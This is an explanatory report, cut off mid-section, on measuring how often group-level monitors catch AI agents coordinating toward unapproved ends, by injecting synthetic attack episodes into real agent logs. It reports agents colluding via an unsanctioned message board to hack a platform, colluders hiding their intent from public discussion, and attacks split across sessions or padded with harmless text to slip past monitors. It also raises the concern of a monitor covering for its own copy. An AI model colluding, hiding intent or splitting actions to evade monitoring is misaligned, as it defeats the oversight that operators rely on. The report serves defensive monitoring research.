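# Injecting synthetic coordinated episodes into real agent traffic to estimate recall

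## Why recall for coordinated agent behaviour is hard to measure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools, reading and writing files, and sending messages. Companies run agents in large numbers, often several to one job, and agents that share a job can also work together on something nobody asked for. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk as a subset of agents forming a coalition and steering the outcome away from what the system is meant to do. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026, when they used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

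A coordinated episode is a bounded stretch of activity in which two or more agents act together towards an end the operator did not approve. Operators look for these episodes with group-level classifiers, which combine the actions of several agents into one score or alarm for the group. Counting a detector's alarms is easy, but its recall, the share of coordinated episodes it catches, is much harder to measure. One way to estimate recall is to plant synthetic attack episodes in real logs and count how many the detector catches. Little has been published on this exact procedure, so much of the evidence comes from related work on insider-threat programmes (which watch an organisation's own staff for misuse of their access), network intrusion, and tests of collusion monitors on simulated groups of agents.

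### What an agent log contains

A detector can only work from the agent log, the record of what the agents did. A typical entry contains a time, an identifier for the agent and its session, and one event. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists the events that an overseer can track. Some are communication: messages between agents, changes to shared data, tool-call arguments (the exact text or values an agent passes to a tool) and notes an agent writes to its memory. Others are outcomes, such as prices, allocations, finished outputs or computing resource use.

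Nakamura and colleagues conclude that neither conversations nor actions alone capture every form of collusion. In their simulated tasks, they found agents that planned in text to collude and then often chose harmless actions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members had a private instruction to push the group towards a particular vote. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote, so a detector limited to the public discussion had nothing to find in those attempts.

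The log also has gaps. When one agent writes a file and another reads it a day later, the log may have no entry linking the two events. Some agents may also run outside the logging system. The share of agent activity that the detector sees is called its coverage, and it is a separate quantity from recall.

### How a group-level classifier works

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example of an attack that no single step reveals. One session lists the files in a system, a second reads a configuration file, a third summarises the credentials, and a fourth sends a "report" to an outside address. If a different agent ran each session, this would be a coordinated episode with four members. Each step could belong to ordinary maintenance work, so a classifier that judges one session at a time lets all four through.

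A group-level classifier handles the same four agents in three steps. Mohsin and Rahman describe their monitor this way, and the pipeline in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) follows the same order.

1. **Score each agent's actions.** The score can come from a text classifier, from a second language model that acts as judge, or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the agent's model. Mohsin and Rahman put their scores on a common scale, so that a score of 3 means three standard deviations above a normal message.
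2. **Combine the scores over time and over agents.** Over time, the monitor can take an agent's latest score, its average so far, or a running total in which small suspicions add up. Over agents, the simplest rule takes the highest score in the group. A scan statistic instead considers every possible set of suspects and asks how far their average lies above everyone else's.
3. **Raise an alarm above a threshold.** The operator sets the threshold on harmless groups, so that only a chosen fraction of them would cross it.

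For a set of suspects C, the scan statistic that Mohsin and Rahman use is

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| is the number of suspects and |rest| the number of other agents. The group's score is the largest value of S(C) over all possible sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twelve agents share a project, that the four in the example each score 2, that the other eight score 0, and that the alarm threshold is 3. If only one agent had scored 2, the statistic would reach 1.9 and nothing would happen. With all four it reaches 3.3, and the alarm names them.

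Adding up scores in this way ignores content, such as whether the "report" contains the credentials, so other designs have a language model read the joined record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one that Anthropic put into production for the feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, typically for all of one user's interactions, and sorts the results for human review. The paper gives the example of a request to click a button on a website, which may be a routine test of the page or one of thousands of clicks in an advertising fraud. The system groups interactions by user, whereas a coordinated episode needs several agents, but the reason for looking at the aggregate is the same.

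Reading all the messages together does not guarantee high recall either. Azarafrooz gave a single model call the full message history in time order, and its recall was roughly half as high on attacks rewritten so that no single session looked wrong as on attacks diluted in other traffic. Each set had only 54 scenarios and the test used one family of models, so the size of the drop is a rough indication.

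### Recall, precision and false-alarm rate

Suppose an operator's detector scores a million groups of agents in a month, and ten of those groups, or 1 in 100,000, are coordinated episodes. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody would know all of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated episodes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless groups | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
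| Total | 1,006 | 998,994 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of coordinated episodes that the detector catches (6 of 10, or 60%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (6 of 1,006, or 0.6%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless groups that raise an alarm (1,000 of 999,990, or about 0.1%). Precision can be very low even when the false-alarm rate is tiny, because harmless groups are so much more common than coordinated ones.

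Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score slightly higher than the 99.9% in the table. The same problem arises in content moderation, where the imbalance is milder. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

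Recall also depends on the alarm threshold. A stricter threshold flags fewer harmless groups but misses more attacks, which is why Mohsin and Rahman define recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their strongest probe caught 86% of collusion attempts when false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless episodes, and 70% when the limit was 0.1%, although much of that performance came from artifacts of how the researchers had set up the episodes. For the operator in the table, the 1% limit would allow about 9,000 more false alarms a month than the 0.1% limit.

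### Why alarms cannot give recall

Reviewers can measure precision by sorting the 1,006 alarms into 6 real episodes and 1,000 false alarms, or estimate it from a random sample if there are too many to read. For the second column of the table, the operator knows only the total, 998,994. The operator can't see that this total consists of 4 missed episodes and 998,990 harmless groups, because nobody investigates a group that raised no alarm. If the detector had missed 40 episodes instead of 4, recall would have been 13%, but the operator would have seen the same 6 confirmed episodes.

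The public figures on one of OpenAI's monitors don't show what share of serious misbehaviour it catches. The monitor reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents one conversation at a time. In five months it covered tens of millions of records of agent activity, the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, and about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. None reached the highest severity level, which is equally consistent with there being no serious misbehaviour and with the monitor missing it.

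OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own. That is 100% recall, but only on the reported cases. GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI governance, objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders learn little from this figure if employees notice only the obvious cases. The objection seems right to me for detectors of any kind, because catching the easy cases doesn't show how well a detector catches the hard ones.

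### Why random sampling fails for rare events

Wei and colleagues show why random sampling, the textbook way to estimate recall, works poorly when violations are rare. In this method, a reviewer reads a random sample of the groups that raised no alarm and counts the attacks among them. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random groups will find 0.1 attacks on average. About nine such audits in ten would find nothing, so the operator could not tell a clean system from one with ten attacks a month.

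The sample size for a useful estimate follows from the standard error of a proportion. To estimate a rate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

random items. Wei and colleagues put this at 95,941 items for a rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000 the same formula gives about 9.6 million, nearly ten times as many groups as the operator in the table has in a month, so in practice the operator would have to read everything. The annotators in that study labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed 9.6 million items would take 16,000 hours, and the joint log of several agents takes far longer to judge than a comment.

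Smarter sampling can reduce the number of labels needed, within limits. Wei and colleagues used a second classifier to sort the unflagged comments into bins, then drew a random sample from each bin and read more from the mixed ones. The estimate stays unbiased even if the second classifier is poor, because humans still make the final judgement. In their simulation, where about 4% of the unflagged comments were toxic, this cut the number of labels from 2,247 to about 940. The same proportional saving at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still leave some four million groups to read.

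### Injection and its central assumption

With injection, evaluators create coordinated attack episodes and place them in the log among the background traffic, which is the real activity of the operator's agents. These are called injected episodes, to distinguish them from organic episodes, which arise without the evaluators. The detector then runs as usual. If the evaluators inject 200 episodes and the detector catches 130, estimated recall is 130/200, or 65%, with a margin of error that depends on the number injected. Evaluators can identify the injected episodes that the detector missed because they know where they put them, and the effort does not grow as organic attacks become rarer.

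GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with synthetic transcripts containing the kind of harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. Coordinated episodes are harder to synthesize because their traces have to appear in the logs of several agents and be consistent with each other. Real background traffic also matters, because a detector's threshold and errors both depend on what the harmless groups around an attack look like. Azarafrooz warns that a score on his benchmark does not support claims about absolute rates on production traffic.

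Estimating recall from injected episodes assumes that the detector catches them about as often as organic ones. GovAI similarly says that such estimates are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Injected and organic episodes can differ as long as the differences don't change the catch rate, but even a difference that no reviewer would notice can change it a great deal.

A detector can catch injected and organic episodes at different rates simply because the two sets contain different mixes of attacks. Suppose it catches 90% of noisy episodes, in which the agents exchange many messages, and 20% of quiet ones. If 80% of the injected episodes are noisy, the estimated recall will be 76%. If only 30% of the organic episodes are noisy, the true recall is 41%. The estimate would be this far off even if every injected episode were a perfect copy of an organic one. The operator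 cannot easily check the mix, because that would require a good collection of organic episodes. Mohsin and Rahman note, citing earlier work on single models, that labelled examples of models deceiving without being asked to are rare.

The three main alternatives to injecting synthetic episodes all have weaknesses. Labelled past incidents are real, but they are few and somebody noticed each of them, so recall measured on them will tend to be too high. A random audit avoids this bias but is hard to carry out. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), from research on searching large document collections, notes that labelling a random sample just to estimate recall is often viewed as too expensive. Sumers and colleagues call human review of unflagged AI traffic impractical at scale and a possible privacy concern. A second, independent detector is cheaper. If it finds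 50 real episodes and the first detector caught 30 of those, the first has an estimated recall of 60%. This estimate holds only if the two detectors miss different things, but detectors that read the same log are likely to miss the same subtle episodes, which again inflates the estimate.

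## Deciding what counts as an episode and what counts as a catch

Suppose an operator's classifier scores groups of agents each week. Over 20 weeks, evaluators inject 100 coordinated episodes, and the classifier flags 80 of them. Estimated recall looks like 80%, but the same results could give 45% under different definitions of an episode and a catch. Before injecting anything, evaluators should write down their definition of an episode and the rule for when an episode counts as caught (the catch rule). Otherwise they may choose, even unintentionally, the definitions that give the best result.

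### Where an episode starts and ends

In a simulation, it is obvious when an episode starts. Mohsin and Rahman's committees each talk for four rounds, and the colluders get their private instruction in round one, two or three, chosen at random. Before that round, a colluder's input is identical to an honest agent's, so there is nothing to detect. Real logs have no such moment, so evaluators have to choose one. A workable choice is to start the episode at the first log entry that serves the unapproved goal and end it at the last.

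In the earlier example of a four-agent attack on a company's credentials, agent A might list the files at 9:00 on Monday, B read the configuration file on Tuesday, C summarise the credentials at 8:00 on Wednesday, and D send them out at 15:00 the same day. An alarm at 10:00 on Wednesday would then come 49 hours after the start and 5 hours before the end. An evaluator who considered listing files too innocent to count and started the clock at C's summary would report a delay of 2 hours. Either starting point is defensible, but evaluators can't compare two detectors' delays unless they measure both from the same point.

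Pauses raise a similar problem. If agents send out a batch of credentials, stop for a week, and then send out another, an alarm on only the second batch could count as catching one episode out of one or one out of two. Evaluators can settle this by setting a maximum gap. Activity with the same goal and overlapping members then counts as one episode if the pause is shorter than, say, ten days.

The operator's log retention period also limits how long an episode can be. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes Anthropic's move towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic had caught several real attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Under a 30-day limit, the log would never contain the whole of a six-week episode.

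### Who counts as a member

The members of an episode are agents, but logs often identify accounts or sessions. One agent can hold several accounts, as happened in a UK AI Security Institute test that ai.rud.is describes, so counting accounts would make that agent look like a group. Counting accounts can also miss agents, because a main agent can start several sub-agents under one account. These sub-agents are separate agents and can be members if their actions serve the unapproved end.

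An incident can involve several agents and cause real damage without being a coordinated episode. In an incident at Anthropic, also in the ai.rud.is account, a main agent started sub-agents, and one of them deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, although no monitoring record exists to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, one agent deleted the jobs by accident.

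Mohsin and Rahman judge membership by behaviour, counting an agent as having decided to collude if it agrees in private or votes for the colluders' option. For agents doing ordinary work, the equivalent would be agreeing to the plan or knowingly taking a step that serves it. That leaves out an agent that runs a script for a colleague without knowing what the script is for. Since evaluators write the roles in an injected episode, they can mark such agents as unwitting helpers and score the detector the same whether or not it names them.

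Mohsin and Rahman built episodes in which some agents refuse an invitation to collude. These agents get the same instruction as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along, and the episodes are treated as harmless. The same choice makes sense for an operator, because an agent that refuses has not acted towards the shared goal. If every invited agent refuses, only the inviter is left, and one agent acting alone is not a coordinated episode. The operator would still want to know about the invitations, but a detector for single agents can look for those.

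Published benchmarks may define an episode differently. Mohsin and Rahman allow anywhere from one colluder to all but one member of the committee, so their recall figures combine cases involving lone agents with cases involving groups.

### Whether failed attempts count

Mohsin and Rahman call an attempt successful only if every colluder voted for the target option. They argue that a test is informative only if it counts every attempt and scores each one before the outcome is visible. In a made-up example, 20 of 50 attempts succeed, and the detector catches 18 of the 20 successes but only 12 of the 30 failures. Recall is then 90% on successes and 60% on all attempts. Recall could plausibly be higher on successes because a group that completes its plan leaves more log entries.

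Counting only successful attempts is a bigger problem once the operator acts on alarms. If an early alarm leads the operator to stop the agents, the attempt fails and isn't counted, so the recall estimate omits the detector's most useful catches.

Plans that nobody carries out, like some that Nakamura and colleagues recorded, are harder to classify. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview describes a single-agent version of the problem. One of the company's monitors flagged 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning texts written to show misaligned thinking. In some of the texts it missed, the model considers a misaligned action and then rejects it. Anthropic says it would like to catch these when the signal is clear. An evaluator who required an action would drop such texts, and the same monitor would probably score higher. For groups of agents, the simplest solution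 is to report episodes that end at the planning stage separately from the rest.

### How many members an alarm must name

An alarm should count as a catch only if it flags at least some of the true members of the injected episode. If agents A to D are stealing credentials and the alarm lists only E and F, who were doing something unusual but harmless, the detector has not found the attack. If any alarm in the right group counted, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would be credited with about 5 of 100 injected episodes by chance.

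A common measure of how well two lists of names agree is the Jaccard overlap, the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |true ∩ named| / |true ∪ named|

If the true members are {A, B, C, D} and the alarm lists {B, C, E}, the two sets share two of five distinct agents, so J = 2/5, or 0.4. A perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. Mohsin and Rahman's monitor reached 1.00 before the vote, but mostly by reading which agents had been instructed to collude.

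This number depends on whether refusers count as members. If E had refused an invitation, an evaluator who counted refusers would compare {A, B, C, D, E} with {B, C, E} and get 3/5 from the same alarm.

Jaccard overlap can also give two different errors the same score. An alarm that names only B and C scores 2/4, or 0.5. An alarm that names all four members and four harmless agents scores 4/8, also 0.5. The first gives an investigator half the group and no harmless agents, while the second gives the whole group plus four agents to clear. If a catch required an overlap of at least 0.5, {B, C} would count and {B, C, E} would not, though one extra name would hardly slow an investigator down. A rule based on counts may work better, such as requiring at least two true members and at most three harmless agents. Two is the natural minimum because an alarm about one agent gives no sign of coordination.

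The number of members required can change recall more than most improvements to the detector would. Suppose that a detector flags each member of an episode with probability 60% and each harmless agent with probability 1%, independently, and that every group has four agents. It raises a group alarm when it has flagged at least m of them. The chance of an alarm is

P(at least m) = Σ C(4, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(4 − k), summed from k = m to 4

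where r is the probability of flagging one agent and C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of four.

| Flagged agents needed for an alarm | Episodes caught | Harmless groups that raise an alarm | False alarms among 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 3.9% | 394 |
| At least 2 | 82% | 0.06% | 6 |
| At least 3 | 48% | 0.0004% | fewer than 1 |
| All 4 | 13% | almost none | fewer than 1 |

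Evaluators who count a single flagged member as a catch must therefore count a single flagged agent in a harmless group as a false alarm. If they use the lenient rule for recall and the strict one for false alarms, they will report 97% recall and a 0.06% false alarm rate, which the detector cannot achieve together at any setting in the table. In practice, flags on members of the same episode will not be independent, because a well-hidden attack tends to hide all of its members. That would lower the 97% and raise the 13%.

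Anthropic's case for its own monitoring resembles the lenient rule. The company expects that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once, so catching one attempt would be enough to expose it. This argument works for repeated, independent attempts by one model but is weaker for a coordinated episode, where one flagged step may look like a minor oddity if nobody connects it to the others.

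### How soon the alarm must come

An alarm at 10:00 on Wednesday leaves five hours to stop agent D from sending the credentials out, while an alarm on Thursday helps only with the clean-up. Whether the Thursday alarm counts as a catch depends on what the detector is for. The monitors that GovAI studied work offline, reviewing actions after the agents have taken them. If such a monitor had to raise its alarm before the last step, it could fail simply because it works offline, so a deadline such as 24 hours after the episode ends would be fairer.

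Average delay is a poor summary because it leaves out missed episodes, which have no delay. A detector that caught only the most obvious attacks, all within minutes, would have a very short average delay. Recall by deadline avoids this problem because it counts missed episodes. In the running example, the classifier might flag 30 of the 100 episodes before their last step, 65 by a day after it and all 80 by a week after it, for recalls of 30%, 65% and 80%.

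### Which stage of the pipeline counts

A monitor's flags usually go through further review. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out common kinds of false positive and summarises what remains. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week and escalate the ones that need further action. For one of the company's two monitors, the second stage discards 95% of what the monitor flagged. A monitor can therefore flag an episode that the filter then discards or a human reviewer misses.

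Suppose that in the running example the filter sends 60 of the 80 flagged episodes to human review, and that the reviewers escalate 45.

| An episode counts as caught when | Episodes out of 100 | Recall | Share passed on from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| the monitor flags it | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| the filter sends it to human review | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| reviewers escalate it | 45 | 45% | 75% |

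All three recalls are correct, but they measure different things. The 80% measures the classifier's performance, and it is the right figure for comparing two classifiers or setting a threshold. The 45% measures how often the organisation would have responded to an attack. A perfect classifier would raise the number of escalated episodes only from 45 to about 56, if the later stages passed on the extra ones at the same rates. A perfect filter, or perfect reviewers, would raise it to 60. An operator who looked only at the first row might miss this and spend its whole effort on the classifier.

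Evaluators should define each stage by what happens to the episode, since organizations use the same words differently. For example, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI escalated conversations with moderate-severity alerts for review, so "escalate" there means sending a conversation to human reviewers. GovAI uses the word for cases that reviewers pass on afterwards.

Incidents flagged by the first stage are sometimes lost later in the pipeline. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the pipeline did not bring either to a researcher's attention, probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk behaviour. Both incidents count as catches if a first-stage flag is enough, but as misses if a catch requires human review.

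A more serious failure involved a content filter unrelated to groups of agents. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human-feedback contractors worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content, and that the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the logging of their flags. No flags could reach a reviewer, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that anyone looking for flagged material later had to go back to the raw transcripts. Sending a test message through the contractors' own system and following it all the way to review probably would have revealed the problem, whereas testing the classifier in isolation would not have.

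### What developers publish about their own tests

GovAI's 2026 study found published information on offline monitoring from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and concludes that outsiders still cannot judge how effective the monitoring is overall. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human. OpenAI's figure covers only the cases that employees reported. GovAI recommends that companies:

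1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand for.

In the running example, the second figure would be 60%. The third would be 75%, because GovAI divides by the 60 reviewed episodes. A reader has to multiply the two figures to get the share of injected episodes that led to a response, which is 45%.

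Both companies have published information about their monitoring coverage. AINews reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal agent activity goes unmonitored, and ai.rud.is lists Anthropic's sampling rates, which range from 100% for some kinds of traffic to 0.02% for others. According to AINews, severe behaviours such as scheming have appeared only in OpenAI's synthetic tests. The company could therefore measure recall on these behaviours only in those tests.

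Anthropic's April 2026 update gives the most detailed counts. The table shows some of them, for the then-current version of the monitor that reads both the prompt and the model's response.

| What Anthropic tested | Number of cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks written by a METR staff member | 10 strategies | 7.5 |
| Transcripts from an internal red-team exercise | 5 transcripts | 5 |
| Internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 7 transcripts | 5 |
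| Attacks that succeeded in the Minimal-LinuxBench test set | 69 | 93% |
| Hard cases from the MonitorBench test set | 20, run three times each | 87% |
| MonitorBench hard cases with long harmless text before and after | not stated | 32% |
| Real internal traffic | not stated | 1% |

The result in the first row depends on what is counted. The monitor largely stopped 7.5 of the 10 strategies, but its catch rate against the best one was close to zero. Counting by strategy gives each one equal weight, but an attacker who always used the best strategy would face a recall near zero rather than 75%. The drop from 87% to 32% is also relevant to injection, because an episode in real logs has harmless activity before and after it. Anthropic says the padded test is less like its actual set-up, in which the monitor runs many times over a single transcript.

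Anthropic also ran a small injection test, placing the five red-team transcripts in one day's traffic. The second stage surfaced four of them. A filter that kept 5% of flagged transcripts at random would have been unlikely to keep even one, so the filter clearly picks out attacks to some extent. This partly fills the gap that GovAI identified, but with only five transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

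None of these figures measures a group of agents acting together, and neither company appears to have published one that does. The April update discusses collusion, but the concern is that a model used as a grader or monitor might cover up for the model it is checking. Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts to look for this and found few important misses. It also ran some small tests of whether a monitoring model would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, though it thinks the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

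Recall on single transcripts is a poor substitute for recall on coordinated episodes. Mohsin and Rahman cite an experiment by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which an attack split across several model instances got past monitors that check one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

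## Building the episodes and fitting them into real logs

The closest precedent for injecting synthetic episodes into real logs comes from insider-threat research. In ADAMS, a 2010s programme sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) added fictional thefts and sabotage to the real computer records of about 5,500 people at one company. Much of the method applies to AI agents, but an agent's log is harder to alter convincingly because it can also record what the agent read and how it reasoned.

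### Four sources of episodes

Evaluators can replay the logs of a past incident, script a scenario, run live agents in a copy of the environment, or have a language model write the logs.

| Source | Main cost | Most realistic part | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed incident | Low, once an incident exists | The agents' behaviour | Outdated names and files; very few cases |
| Scripted scenario | Expert time for every new script | The plan, if it follows a known case | Steps that are too tidy; only attacks the writer thought of |
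| Live agents in a copy | A working copy of the systems, and computing time | The log entries and the links between them | A copy with too little other activity; agents that misbehave on request |
| Logs written by a language model | Low per episode | Single messages | Entries that contradict each other; too few errors |

Old logs need editing before they can be replayed, because they describe the company as it was at the time. Suppose that agents A to D stole the credentials last spring and that the configuration file has since moved. A replayed log would show agent B opening a file that no longer exists. Evaluators would have to rename agents and files, shift every timestamp by the same amount, and check that each step would still work. Cisco Talos' *Introducing EvidenceForge* argues that public datasets are a poor substitute, because many are too heavily anonymised to resemble the original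 logs and the rest are stale and narrow. It offers no measurements for these claims, and Cisco Talos is promoting an alternative, a generator of synthetic security logs.

A script gives evaluators control over who does what and when, but each new attack takes work to write. Glasser and Lindauer's *Bridging the Gap* describes the fully synthetic office logs they made for ADAMS before the programme turned to real ones. They wrote each threat individually, with advice from counter-intelligence experts, and extended their software by hand each time, so they produced few distinct threats. A detector can do well on so few threats simply because its designers and the scriptwriters imagined the same attacks.

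Evaluators can run live agents instead of writing most of the episode themselves. They give four agents their roles in the credential theft, let them work in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the company's systems), and keep the logs. If agent C saves a file and D opens it, the logging software records both events in the right order and format. Cisco Talos says that simulating attacks on ordinary networks needs real infrastructure and scales poorly when testers want variety, and that a hired red team takes weeks to produce one scenario. Variety should be easier to get with language-model agents, which can play the same roles many times and make different choices.

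The main weakness of using live agents is that they have to be instructed to misbehave. An agent told to steal may do it more openly than one that gets the idea during its work. Evaluators also have to keep the instruction out of anything the detector reads, because Mohsin and Rahman's monitor identified colluders mostly by reading which agents had received one.

Having a language model write the logs is the quickest way to get many episodes. Cisco Talos argues that existing synthetic generators create events independently, so a log might show D sending a file that C never saved. This fault would be especially damaging in a coordinated episode, because a group-level classifier is built to detect such links between events. Still, a language model should imitate AI agents' messages better than office email, since the real messages also come from a language model. It would be best to use the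 same model as the operator's agents, so that the detector can't pick out the injected messages by their style.

Glasser and Lindauer's generator predates modern language models, but their main lesson still applies. Synthetic data is realistic only in the respects that somebody specified and tested. They added inconsistencies to their logs on purpose, yet the real logs turned out to be much messier, and in different places. They also warn that researchers can use synthetic logs to test whether a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not to learn whether those employees are more likely to be thieves, because the people who made the data decided how thieves behave.

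A mixture is probably best for most operators. A script, based on a recorded incident if one exists, can set the roles and the order of the steps. Live agents can then carry it out in a sandbox, and evaluators can fit the resulting logs into real background traffic.

### How ADAMS inserted its attacks

ADAMS used monitoring software on the company's computers to record logins, file use, email, instant messages, printing, web browsing and running programs. It collected about 1,000 actions per person per day and replaced names with codes. Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe this set-up and the first results of PRODIGAL, the detection system they built for the programme, in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*.

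The red team, led by the CERT security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, worked from case studies of real insider attacks. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) compares the job to writing a crime series. The team scripted each test case as an episode with fictional characters, matched each character to a real employee with a similar job and activities, and blended the character's actions into that employee's records. The same script with different employees, or in a different period, counted as a new test case.

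Adding a fictional attack to a real person's activity avoids a problem that a fully synthetic attacker would have. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, points out that malicious insiders spend most of their time on legitimate work, and that an insider who stopped doing it would stand out for that reason alone. In ADAMS, the employee's real work continued around the fictional theft.

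The red team's main scenario in the first two months was a coordinated attack in which three insiders, in contact by instant message and email, steal intellectual property to start their own company. In October 2012 the team inserted this scenario twice, with a different group of three each time. The scripts kept communication to a minimum to make detection hard. One theft added 527 events and the other 468, about half a percent of what the people involved did that month. A surge in file activity, spread roughly equally over the three people and five consecutive days, revealed the thefts.

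In ADAMS, the red team wrote its scenarios without detailed knowledge of the detectors, and the PRODIGAL team did not train on the inserted records. According to *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, the red team's records started in a separate part of the database, went through the same conversion software as the real ones, and joined them only afterwards. A record that skipped the conversion might have had a missing field or an odd date format, and a detector could have reacted to that.

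PRODIGAL then scored every user-day (one person's activity on one day). The red team waited until the results were in to hand over its restricted record of what it had inserted.

### What PRODIGAL detected

The table compares two of PRODIGAL's detectors on attack days (user-days that contained inserted activity). RPAD looks for unusual combinations of all the recorded features. The Ambitious Leader detector adds up the file activity of each person and everyone they exchange instant messages with, so it comes closer to a group-level classifier. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack day ranks above a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

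| Detector and month | AUC | Attack days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, September (98 attack days) | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Ambitious Leader, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| RPAD, October (44 attack days) | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Ambitious Leader, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

RPAD has a much higher AUC than the Ambitious Leader detector, but an analyst with time to read 500 user-days in September would have found only 3 of the 98 attack days with RPAD (3% recall), compared with 43 using Ambitious Leader (44%). AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would send analysts tens of thousands of user-days, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee useful recall.

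The Ambitious Leader detector's designers did not know the red team's script, but by luck they had built it for a similar scheme, in which a ringleader recruits colleagues to steal different parts of a secret. The detector also skipped 33 of the September attack days because they didn't fit its assumptions.

Results differ depending on whether the unit is an episode or a user-day. Young and colleagues report that in October the best detector ranked one day from each of the two thefts 17th and 13th among about 150,000 user-days, so an analyst reading from the top would have had a lead on both thefts after 17 user-days. Recall was 2 out of 2 if flagging one member counts as detecting the episode. These ranks aren't enough to calculate recall if an alarm must name two members, because each rank belongs to one person on one day.

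Goldberg and colleagues later covered 16 months of data, with 54 inserted cases from 28 scenarios. PRODIGAL's combined score, which merges the results of many detectors, averaged an AUC of 0.85. The best single detector changed from month to month, and results varied widely even between cases with the same script. In June 2013, the red team inserted three cases of a scheme to steal data through screenshots. A detector for intellectual property theft reached an AUC of 0.98 on one and 0.47 on the other two, slightly worse than guessing. An operator who had injected only one of the three might have judged the detector excellent or useless, depending on which one it was.

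A detector can also score poorly because of the choice of scripts. PRODIGAL's detector for unusual web use did about as well as guessing in the first two months, and Senator and colleagues attribute this to the inserted scenarios lacking significant web activity. The detector might still have caught attacks that ran through the web.

### Attacks already in the background

ADAMS treated all real employee activity as legitimate. Senator and colleagues consider this assumption valid because malicious insiders are so rare. When it is wrong, detecting a real malicious insider counts as a false alarm.

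This hardly affects the false-alarm rate, since even ten organic attack days among 150,000 would change it by less than 0.01 percentage points. It can affect precision more. Suppose the top 50 user-days contain 9 inserted attack days and 5 organic ones. Measured precision would be 9/50, or 18%, when the true figure is 14/50, or 28%.

Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure true recall, precision or false-alarm rates without knowing what the live data contained. They can measure only how well PRODIGAL detects the red team's cases. They also ran PRODIGAL in a separate environment on real data with no inserted attacks, so that security staff could assess the highest-scoring user-days.

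An operator of AI agents could likewise read the top-ranked groups and set aside any organic episodes before injecting anything. This check is more important for agents than for employees. Thousands of agents may run on the same model and could misbehave in the same way at the same time, so assuming a clean background is less safe.

### Adapting an attack to its surroundings

ADAMS matched attacks to their surroundings by choosing suitable people. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes ID2T, a free tool that automates a similar step in network security. ID2T adds synthetic attacks to a recording of network traffic.

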